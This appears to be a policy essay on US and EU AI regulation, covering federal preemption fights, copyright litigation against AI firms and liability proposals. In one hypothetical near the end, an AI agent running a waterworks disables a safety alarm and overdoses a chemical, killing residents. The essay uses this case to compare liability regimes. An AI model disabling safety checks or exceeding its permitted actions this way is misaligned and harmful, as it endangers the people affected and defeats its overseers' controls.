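The Senate took up the ten-year ban, known as the moratorium, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate's budget procedure requires only a simple majority but excludes most matters unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

SAG-AFTRA, children's charities, AI safety groups and 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so four Republicans could defeat it if all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to remove it. Josh Hawley and Susan Collins were already against it, which made Marsha Blackburn's vote valuable. She represents Tennessee, whose 2024 ELVIS Act protects people's voices from AI imitation and has strong support in the music business.

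On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption excluded laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Replica laws burden AI companies by design, requiring them to get consent or remove content, so a company could have argued in court that the exemption didn't apply.

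Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said the text could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should first pass a children's online safety law and a privacy framework. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Cruz and others who had supported the moratorium voted to remove it once they knew they would lose, so the margin overstates the opposition.

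The compromise was almost purely a separate settlement, since performers and parents would have kept most of their state laws while safety advocates would have got nothing. When it collapsed, so did the moratorium, and California and New York adopted their catastrophic-risk laws within six months. Blackburn had not been campaigning about biological weapons, so she and the musicians and parents she spoke for helped the safety advocates unintentionally.

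How much they helped is less certain. Other Republicans might have supplied the missing votes without her. Even if the clause had passed, California might have given up the broadband money and kept its laws, although critics disputed how much money a state would have had to give up. Still, few other cases offer such good evidence of an accidental ally, because the clause directly threatened the safety laws and a senator who cared about other things helped defeat it.

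Blackburn had objected only to the terms of preemption, so others could still offer her better ones. She wanted Congress to put federal protections in place before it blocked state laws.

### An order and a framework

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The lawmakers failed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead.

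A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order works indirectly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump also asked two advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules.

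The order says this law should ensure that "copyrights are respected", but neither copyright nor replicas are on its list of state laws that the advisers must not propose to preempt. The list covers child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, with other exemptions to be decided later. Publishers lost little, since their copyrights did not depend on state law. Performers had more to worry about, because the order did not guarantee an exemption for the replica laws that Newsom had signed at their union's headquarters.

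The White House published its recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. The administration said it believed that training on copyrighted works was lawful but that the courts should decide. It recommended that Congress not interfere with that decision, but said Congress could make it easier for rights holders to bargain collectively over licences. It also suggested a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas, with exceptions for parody and news.

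Leaving fair use to the courts spared publishers a law declaring that training is fair use, but it also denied them a law declaring that it isn't. The administration was not neutral in asking Congress to stay out of the dispute, because its Justice Department had backed OpenAI in the New York case.

Safety advocates got much less from the framework. It called for national security agencies to have enough expertise to understand the most advanced models, but included no duty to test them. It also proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, the purpose of laws like SB 53. The privacy group EPIC described the framework as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reported.

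EPIC has opposed each of these moves, arguing that the executive branch has no power to override state law. This argument applies equally to SB 53 and to privacy laws. An exemption for privacy would not resolve that objection, because it would not make the president's claim any more lawful. That makes EPIC a steadier partner on this issue than a group defending a single state law.

### Blackburn's draft

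Two days before the White House released its framework, Blackburn published a discussion draft under which copying protected works without permission to train AI would not be fair use. The draft would also have created a federal replica right, imposed duties to protect children online, and required the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks. In return, it would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk and many state laws on replicas.

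This was the most generous offer publishers had received. One sentence of it would have settled the question their lawyers had spent three years arguing in court. It was also a serious offer to safety advocates, who would have given up duties that applied in a few states in return for duties that applied nationwide.

The fair use rule was probably the draft's greatest weakness. Almost every large AI developer depends on fair use, so even a company willing to accept catastrophic-risk duties, as Anthropic did in California, would have had a strong reason to fight the whole draft. EFF would have fought it too. The White House wanted the courts to decide the fair use question, so the draft's most valuable promise to creators conflicted with the president's own policy.

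A package like this makes it easy for negotiators to keep the provisions that face little opposition and drop the ones that face more. By June, public descriptions of the deal Blackburn was negotiating mentioned neither the fair use rule nor the catastrophic-risk duties.

### Child safety and replicas for a three-year override

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) described the new terms on 10 June, citing Axios. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years. In exchange, it would pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), federal age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a right to control digital replicas of their own voice and appearance.

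Blackburn's spokesperson described the deal more modestly, as a package with limited preemption in particular subject areas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). SB 53 would survive if Congress overrode only state laws on replicas and child safety, but if Congress blocked state AI regulation in general, California's safety duties would lapse for three years with nothing in their place.

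NO FAKES was an attractive bill to include in such a package. It bans distributing unauthorised deepfakes and products designed primarily to make them, and it requires platforms to take them down. SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures for it, and even YouTube and TikTok supported it. The bill does little about catastrophic risk, because a general chatbot that can explain how to grow a virus is not designed primarily to make deepfakes.

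The bill could also attract Democratic votes. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Chris Coons, who sponsored NO FAKES, and seven of his co-sponsors were Democrats. With their votes and those of all 53 Republicans, the package would have had 61. Two Republican defections would have left it short of 60, though, and Hawley had already opposed the moratorium. Democrats who supported NO FAKES also did not necessarily want to suspend California's safety law in return.

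Similarly, SAG-AFTRA's letter supporting the replica bill does not show that the union accepted a block on state AI laws. The June package offered a separate settlement, but it does not prove that the union accepted one.

Privacy groups would have had to accept a bad trade. Age verification usually requires websites to collect identity documents or face scans, including from adults, and a company that stores millions of passport scans is an attractive target for thieves. EFF has opposed KOSA, NO FAKES and mandatory age checks, mostly because it fears they will restrict lawful speech.

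The table shows what each offer made up to June would have meant. Where reports of an offer differ, the table uses the broader version of the override.

| Offer | Creators | Privacy groups | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025** | Keep likeness laws that are not too burdensome; lose AB 2013 for five years | Keep child safety laws on the same condition; lose state privacy rules specific to AI | Gain nothing; lose state catastrophic-risk laws |
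| **Executive order, December 2025** | Gain a promise about copyright; replica and disclosure laws at risk | Child safety laws spared in the proposed federal law; other AI rules at risk | Gain nothing; state laws at risk from lawsuits |
| **White House framework, March 2026** | Gain a proposed replica right; no decision on fair use; lose state rules on AI development | Keep general consumer and child protection laws; lose state rules on AI development | Gain expertise in security agencies; lose state rules on AI development |
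| **Blackburn's draft, March 2026** | Gain a rule that training is not fair use and a replica right; lose many state replica laws | Gain child safety duties; lose the broad fair use that EFF defends | Gain national duties on catastrophic risk; lose state ones |
| **Package, June 2026** | Gain a replica right; lose AB 2013 for three years | Gain child safety duties; lose anonymity to age checks, and state AI rules | Gain nothing; lose state laws for three years |

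The package stalled over the summer. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic path through the Senate. The House overwhelmingly approved its own child safety package on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) notes that it differed from the Senate's versions. If Congress can agree on child safety separately, parents have less reason to accept preemption in exchange for it.

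### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

In the House, a different pair of negotiators offered safety advocates a deal. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan must explain how the developer protects its unreleased weights, responds to serious incidents, and addresses the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight.

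In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate how people use AI. This would probably have left most replica laws in force, because an actor usually objects to what someone does with a fake of her voice. But Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would preempt AB 2013 and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. Creators would have lost a disclosure rule so that safety advocates could gain a national one, the reverse of the bargain Blackburn was discussing with the White House.

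Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Safety advocates had some reason to accept. Trahan's office promised federal auditing standards, whereas SB 53 requires no audits. Trump had just created federal reviews for new frontier models, but they were voluntary, so binding duties would have been a gain.

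Two safety groups still opposed preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it did too little to justify preempting state laws.

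Their objection is reasonable even if the federal duties are stronger than today's state laws, because part of the value of a state law is that legislators can improve it. California went from a veto to a signed law in exactly a year, while Congress had passed no comparable law. But a few states acting alone cannot easily run the classified tests that some national security risks require, so a well-staffed federal regulator might be worth losing a good deal of flexibility.

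The next version, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, was closer to what critics wanted. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas only: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, protections for minors, and rules for companies that use AI. AB 2013 would be more likely to survive, although a developer could argue that describing training data counts as risk transparency.

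On 19 November, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. That would address Carson's complaint almost exactly.

The Senate talks went further on safety. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in September that negotiators wanted developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable precautions.

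Safety advocates lost something close to a power to block releases when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 contains nothing like it. The Senate was therefore offering them a power they could not get in California, in exchange for giving up the weakened laws they had won there.

| | Creators | Privacy groups | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **House draft, June 2026** | Gain nothing; lose AB 2013 and part of a content-marking law; keep laws on the use of AI | Lose AB 2013's disclosure about personal information; keep laws on the use of AI | Gain national plans and audits; lose state laws on AI development for three years |
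| **FRONTIER Act with Trahan's floor** | Probably keep AB 2013 and replica laws | Keep general privacy laws and rules for users of AI | Gain a national minimum; keep stronger state laws |
| **Senate talks, September 2026** | No known gain; could lose state AI laws | No known gain; could lose state AI laws | Gain a duty to prevent catastrophe and a power to block releases; lose state laws |

Cruz negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, but they never published a text. They disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns in public. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan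 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

Child safety legislation may have delayed the bill. Cruz had scheduled a committee session before the August recess, then cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. If that was his reason, the two issues were competing for legislative time, which made children's groups rivals of the safety advocates. But the senators still had not settled the main questions by September, so an August session might have produced nothing.

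### A race to settle first

The bargains proposed in 2026 gave creators and safety advocates a reason to distrust each other. In June, Blackburn's package offered performers a federal right, and the House draft offered safety advocates federal safety duties. In exchange, each proposal would preempt state laws that the other group wanted to keep.

Suppose each group values its own state laws at 4 points. If both refuse to deal, each keeps its 4. If only one settles, it gets a federal law worth 6, and the other loses its state laws and gets 0. If both rush to settle, each has an even chance of being first and getting the 6, so each averages 3. So each group does better by rushing, whether the other refuses (6 instead of 4) or rushes (3 instead of 0). But when both rush, both end up worse off than if both had refused.

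The numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the conflict. A federal law can leave the other group's laws alone, as the House draft probably did with replicas, and a narrower override gives each group less reason to race. Carson and Steinhauser also declined an offer aimed at their concerns. One reason may be that safety advocates expect to need new state laws as models improve, whereas a performer who wins a good federal replica right has most of what she wanted.

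### Cruz blocks the NO FAKES Act

Performers then tried to get their bill, NO FAKES, passed on its own rather than as part of a package. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it by voice vote on 18 June. On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but Cruz objected.

Cruz said he was worried about free speech, including satire and the AI-generated pictures that Trump shares on social media. Raw Story reports that Cruz had supported the bill in committee and offered to keep working with Blackburn. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz had blocked a separate AI safety bill the day before, so supporters of neither bill could claim that he favoured the other.

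A more strategic explanation is that if NO FAKES passed alone, nobody could use it again to win support for preemption. But Cruz may have been sincere about his concerns about speech, which he had raised at the committee stage and which senators from both parties shared. The trade association NetChoice had warned that fear of penalties, which could reach $750,000 per work, would make platforms remove lawful posts.

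The block left performers with their state laws, so they still had a reason to defend them. If NO FAKES had passed as a separate bill, performers would have gained a federal right without giving up any safety law, and would have had less to lose from the next moratorium. That could have weakened the coalition even if nobody had intended the bill as a settlement.

### After the midterm elections

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law that broadly preempts state AI rules. Pending bills, including NO FAKES and the FRONTIER Act, will expire if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

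ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to. But federal pressure may have had an effect in Colorado, which had passed a broad law in 2024 on AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Colorado's politicians had already delayed the original law under pressure from business. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

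In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal consumer law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such authority. If a court accepted the theory, companies would probably try to use it to challenge other state AI laws, including those on catastrophic risk.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but describes a federal standard as possible. In October, Cantwell presented her own plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass, so they may have to offer some preemption in return for safety duties.

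Trahan's floor is the most promising compromise for all three groups because it would let states keep their stronger laws, but it can be difficult to decide which law is stronger. For example, a federal law might require developers to report every serious incident within 72 hours. That would be stricter than California's 15-day deadline for most incidents, but looser than its 24-hour deadline when lives are in imminent danger. A judge could keep the stricter deadline in each situation, or could find California's law weaker overall and strike down all of it, including the 24-hour rule.

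## Lawsuits and liability rules

While Congress argued over a federal AI law, publishers and authors sued AI companies, mostly to get payment or control over their work. But a lawsuit can also affect safety if it forces a company to reveal how its systems work, costs enough to slow the company down, or changes who must pay when AI hurts someone.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. By 2025 the case had reached discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT recited its articles to ordinary users. OpenAI's chat records could help show this, but the company normally erased deleted chats within 30 days.

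On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output even if a user had deleted it. The order did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, but most other users could no longer get OpenAI to delete a conversation permanently.

OpenAI fought the order and wrote in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that these users "have nothing to do with the lawsuit". One of them tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang replied that a company storing its own records for a lawsuit is not a surveillance programme. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

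The order took some privacy from a very large number of people and did almost nothing for safety, even though safety advocates also want companies to keep usage records. It was in force in June 2025, when OpenAI flagged and banned the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, and it would have preserved a copy of the attacker's chats even if the attacker had deleted them. But OpenAI stored the extra data separately and let only a small legal and security team see it, so its misuse investigators presumably could not search it for other dangerous users.

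### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The two sides later discussed a random sample of 20 million, a figure OpenAI had proposed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and education customers.

OpenAI then changed its position and offered to run its own search of the sample for conversations involving the plaintiffs. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Wang rejected this and ordered the company to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant. But it had also accused the Times of manipulating ChatGPT into reciting articles, and testing that claim required seeing how ChatGPT responded to other users.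 According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, this was one of Wang's reasons.

On 5 January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had removed or masked names and other identifying details and set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. The newspaper had pointed out that Anthropic was willing to hand over five million conversations in another case. OpenAI objected that a rival's decision should not count against its users.

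Removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous. Someone who asks about a rare disease, a divorce and a job at the only sawmill in town may be easy to recognise. In 2006, two New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from web searches that AOL had published without names.

The plaintiffs kept asking for more records. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block the recitation of protected books and articles.

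In October, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the first sample of 20 million chats, or about one in 833,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This is OpenAI's own count, and the older logs may show a higher rate. Even at OpenAI's rate, the 1.4 billion chats that the Times first demanded would contain about 1,700 verbatim outputs.

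### What safety researchers could learn from discovery

The newspapers' lawyers received the 20 million ChatGPT conversations for use in the lawsuit, and they are searching them for newspaper articles. They cannot pass the conversations to a biosecurity laboratory, although safety researchers could learn a lot from them. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a request for help with a weapon, the sample would contain about 200 such requests, enough to study how people phrase them and how often ChatGPT complies.

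The court's procedure for sharing the chats could be more useful to safety advocates than the chats themselves. The court accepted that a company can remove identifying details from millions of conversations and let a hostile outsider examine them under supervision. It also refused to let the company do the searching itself. An auditor checking for dangerous use would want the same terms, since a company might not search for problems it hasn't thought of. A regulator would still need a law allowing it to request this access, because Judge Wang's power came from a pending lawsuit.

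A win for OpenAI would not have helped safety much either. Users would have kept more control over their chats, and some might have spoken more freely to a chatbot about violent thoughts. That could help or hurt, depending on how the chatbot answered. OpenAI would also have gained a precedent for refusing outsiders access on privacy grounds. Safety advocates probably have more to fear from that precedent than from losing old chats about newspaper articles.

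Discovery has revealed much more about training data than the official summaries have. Authors suing Meta obtained internal messages in which employees discussed downloading pirated books. Authors suing Anthropic learned that it had first downloaded pirated books, then bought millions of printed ones, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The EU's form has no questions that would have brought out these details about Anthropic.

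However, lawyers can demand only evidence relevant to their claims. A novelist's lawyer can ask which books a company copied, but would struggle to justify asking whether its model can design a toxin. The evidence relevant to suits over physical harm is closer to what safety advocates want to know. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with him. Their lawyers have good grounds to ask how the company tested the model and what its staff knew about the risks.

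### Anthropic's pirated books

Anthropic has made the largest copyright payment so far. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued the company in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but the pirated downloads were not.

He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, because it had only changed their format and had not given copies to anyone else. But the company had kept the pirated copies in a permanent library, and later using some of them for training did not make that library lawful.

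Alsup then let the authors sue as a class, which greatly increased the potential damages. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes. For the 482,460 works that ended up on the settlement list, the total would have been about $72 billion at that maximum and about $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 per work.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, after Alsup had retired. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, split among each copyright's owners. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works.

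The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of these books, but not over its models' output or anything the company did after 25 August 2025, so the settlement did not license future use. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain a model.

### What $1.5 billion means to Anthropic

The settlement was painful but affordable for Anthropic when it was made. The company had promised the authors a sum equal to about 12% of the $13 billion it had just raised from investors. Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic is paying in four instalments, from $300 million in October 2025 to a final payment due in September 2027.

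Fourteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share sale, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The settlement was less than 2% of that. After the first day of trading, the stock market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, over a thousand times what it had agreed to pay the authors.

Developers nevertheless face much greater financial risk from copyright law than from current safety law. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the Anthropic settlement equals 1,500 maximum fines. A developer therefore has more financial reason to worry about where it obtained books than about an error in its catastrophic-risk report.

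The settlement also gave developers little reason to train less. Buying all seven million books it downloaded at $20 each would have cost Anthropic $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. After Alsup's ruling, the sensible response was to keep training and buy the books. The size of the payment depended on how many works Anthropic had pirated, and it would have been the same even if the resulting model could help someone start a pandemic.

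### Have lawsuits delayed a model?

Some people worried about AI have suggested that safety donors fund copyright suits to slow developers down, but there is little evidence that lawsuits have delayed powerful models.

Thomson Reuters sued the legal search start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020, and Ross shut down its platform the next year. Ross blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal, so the copyright suit stopped an AI product before any judge had ruled on it. But the product, a search engine that found court opinions for lawyers, was not dangerous.

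Lawsuits by music companies have also affected which models people can use and how. After settling with Universal Music in October 2025, the song generator Udio stopped letting users download their songs. Its competitor Suno agreed with Warner Music to replace its existing models with licensed ones. Again, though, nobody feared that these models would cause a catastrophe.

The leading chatbot companies show no comparable effect. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than a month after announcing its settlement. OpenAI has been defending itself against lawsuits by authors since 2023 and has since gone from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. No judge has blocked the release of a leading general-purpose model, and neither company has publicly blamed a copyright suit for a late release, though either might have released its models a little sooner without the lawsuits.

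Privacy complaints have caused longer delays, though mostly to the use of particular data. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after complaints from noyb and a request from the Irish regulator. It resumed nearly a year later. A German consumer group made a last attempt to stop the training in May 2025, but a court in Cologne refused. Meta could still develop new models without the posts, and it released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 during the pause.

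A court could go much further than judges have so far by ordering the destruction of AI models. The Times asked for this in its original complaint, for models that contain its work. Copyright law lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies, but a judge could award damages instead, and an order limited to the models in the complaint would mostly affect old ones.

Anthropic's lawyers have made the best case that a broad ruling would hurt AI developers. In a suit over song lyrics, the company argued that it had to collect essentially all publicly available text to train a general-purpose model, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). If so, a rule requiring permission for every page would be a serious obstacle. But Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate, because copying more than it needed would weaken its fair use defence.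 Developers can also train on licensed text and on text generated by other models. Under a broad ruling, they would probably still lose some time and money, but nobody knows how much.

Even a real delay would not necessarily make AI safer. Researchers might use an extra six months to find a way to stop models from hiding their mistakes, or the developer might use the time to train a bigger model. Copyright suits also do not single out the most careless companies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while most of the industry opposed it or kept quiet, and was also the first to pay a billion-dollar copyright settlement. If a lawsuit drained money from one developer, a less cautious competitor could overtake it.

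The most likely safety benefit comes indirectly from the filters that companies install to avoid being sued. In the lyrics case, Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to keep its safeguards against reciting songs and to apply them to new models. Engineers who build such filters may also learn something about blocking dangerous answers. But a lyrics filter can check answers against a list of known songs, and that method could miss instructions for making a toxin if the model worded them in a new way.

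### The next fair use rulings

The law on AI training is less settled than either side's press releases suggest. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that the two California judges who ruled for AI developers in June 2025 based their decisions on the facts of their own cases. Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta, stressed that his decision bound only the 13 authors who had sued and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

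According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning of the September 2026 ruling against Ross in chatbot cases, although the Ross case did not involve generative AI.

The music publishers' case against Anthropic could produce the next ruling. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes a hearing at which the judge seemed open to the company's defence. But on 30 October she called its fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. In November a judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

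In New York, the authors and OpenAI finished their written arguments by 24 November, and the court still has to schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

The amount at stake could be much larger than in Anthropic's case. Rijo reports that the news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. At $3,000 each, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe about $32 billion. They could owe far less, because a judge may count a whole newspaper issue as one work, and a settlement would probably come at a discount.

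The ruling will affect safety advocates mostly by changing what publishers do next. If OpenAI wins, newspapers will have to ask Congress for what they couldn't get in court, so they will have more reason to join a coalition behind an AI bill and to insist on a copyright clause that developers hate. If OpenAI loses, it will probably appeal while negotiating licences, which would weaken publishers' interest in such a coalition.

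### Who could sue over data and who could sue over injuries

Copyright suits make developers pay for copying, not for deaths and injuries. Three proposals show how different these kinds of liability are.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act in July 2025. It would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work, including for AI training, without their express prior consent. A company could not hide that consent in its terms of service or force people into private arbitration. A successful plaintiff would get the actual loss, three times the company's profit from the misuse, or $1,000, whichever is largest.

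A chatbot company may have trained on posts by 100 million Americans. If they all sued together, they could claim $100 billion at the bill's minimum of $1,000 each, more than Anthropic raised in its share sale. The bill could therefore slow AI development much more than any copyright suit has. Liability would not depend on whether a model was dangerous, so a developer that obtained everyone's consent could release a dangerous model without owing anything under the bill.

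In September 2025 the same two senators introduced a separate bill on safety testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Because the bills are separate, a legislator who dislikes the data bill can still vote for the tests. Neither bill has become law.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. In most of Europe, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. This is difficult when the cause lies somewhere in a model's billions of weights and the developer has all the records.

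Under the directive, a victim with a plausible claim could have asked a court to make the company disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. If the victim established a relevant fault that was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that it had. The victim would still have had to show that the output caused the harm. The company could have challenged both presumptions with its own evidence.

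The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. Technology companies had lobbied against the proposal, while consumer groups wanted to keep it. There is no good evidence that publishers or privacy groups contributed much to its failure.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft, which also offered creators a rule on fair use, took its liability clauses largely from an earlier bill on AI and product safety. These clauses treat an AI system much like a car or a drug. An injured person, a state attorney general or the US attorney general could sue a developer for careless design, failure to warn of dangers, breaking a promise about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition.

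To compare the three, suppose a city's waterworks lets an AI agent control the chemicals that disinfect drinking water. The agent turns off an alarm that keeps interrupting its work, then adds far too much of one chemical. Forty people die and 300 fall ill. The developer's tests had shown that the agent sometimes disabled alarms. The developer had also trained the agent on thousands of novels without asking permission.

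| | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may sue** | People whose data or copyrighted work the company used | Injured people, or others acting for them | Injured people, state attorneys general, the US attorney general |
| **For what harm** | Use without consent | Any harm that national fault law compensates | Death, injury, damage to property and some other losses |
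| **What they must prove** | The company used the material without express prior consent | Fault, and harm caused by the AI's output; a court may presume the link between fault and output | A careless or defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise, and harm that resulted |
| **After the waterworks accident** | Novelists can sue; poisoned residents cannot | Residents can sue and ask for the test results | Residents and governments can sue |

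Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the novelists could have sued before the accident, and their claims would be worth the same after it. The poisoned residents would have no claim unless the company had also used their data. Even then, they could not recover their hospital bills, because the use of their data did not poison them. They would have to rely on state law on negligence and defective products.

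The directive would have helped the residents get the developer's test results, since the AI Act classifies safety components of a water supply as high-risk. If the tests showed that the developer had breached a safety duty, such as making the system robust, the court could have presumed that this fault led the agent to disable the alarm. The developer could still have contested the case, perhaps by arguing that the waterworks had ignored its instructions, but the residents would not have had to explain the agent's weights to a judge.

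Under Blackburn's draft, the residents' lawyers could argue that the developer should have made it impossible for the agent to disable alarms. The developer's own tests would be strong evidence that it knew of the danger, and the lawyers could probably obtain them under American discovery rules without a special clause. If the residents could not afford to sue, their state's attorney general could sue instead.

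The EU has a partial substitute for the directive it abandoned. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The residents could therefore sue over an agent sold after that date. The law covers people's injuries and damage to their private property, but not the waterworks' own losses.

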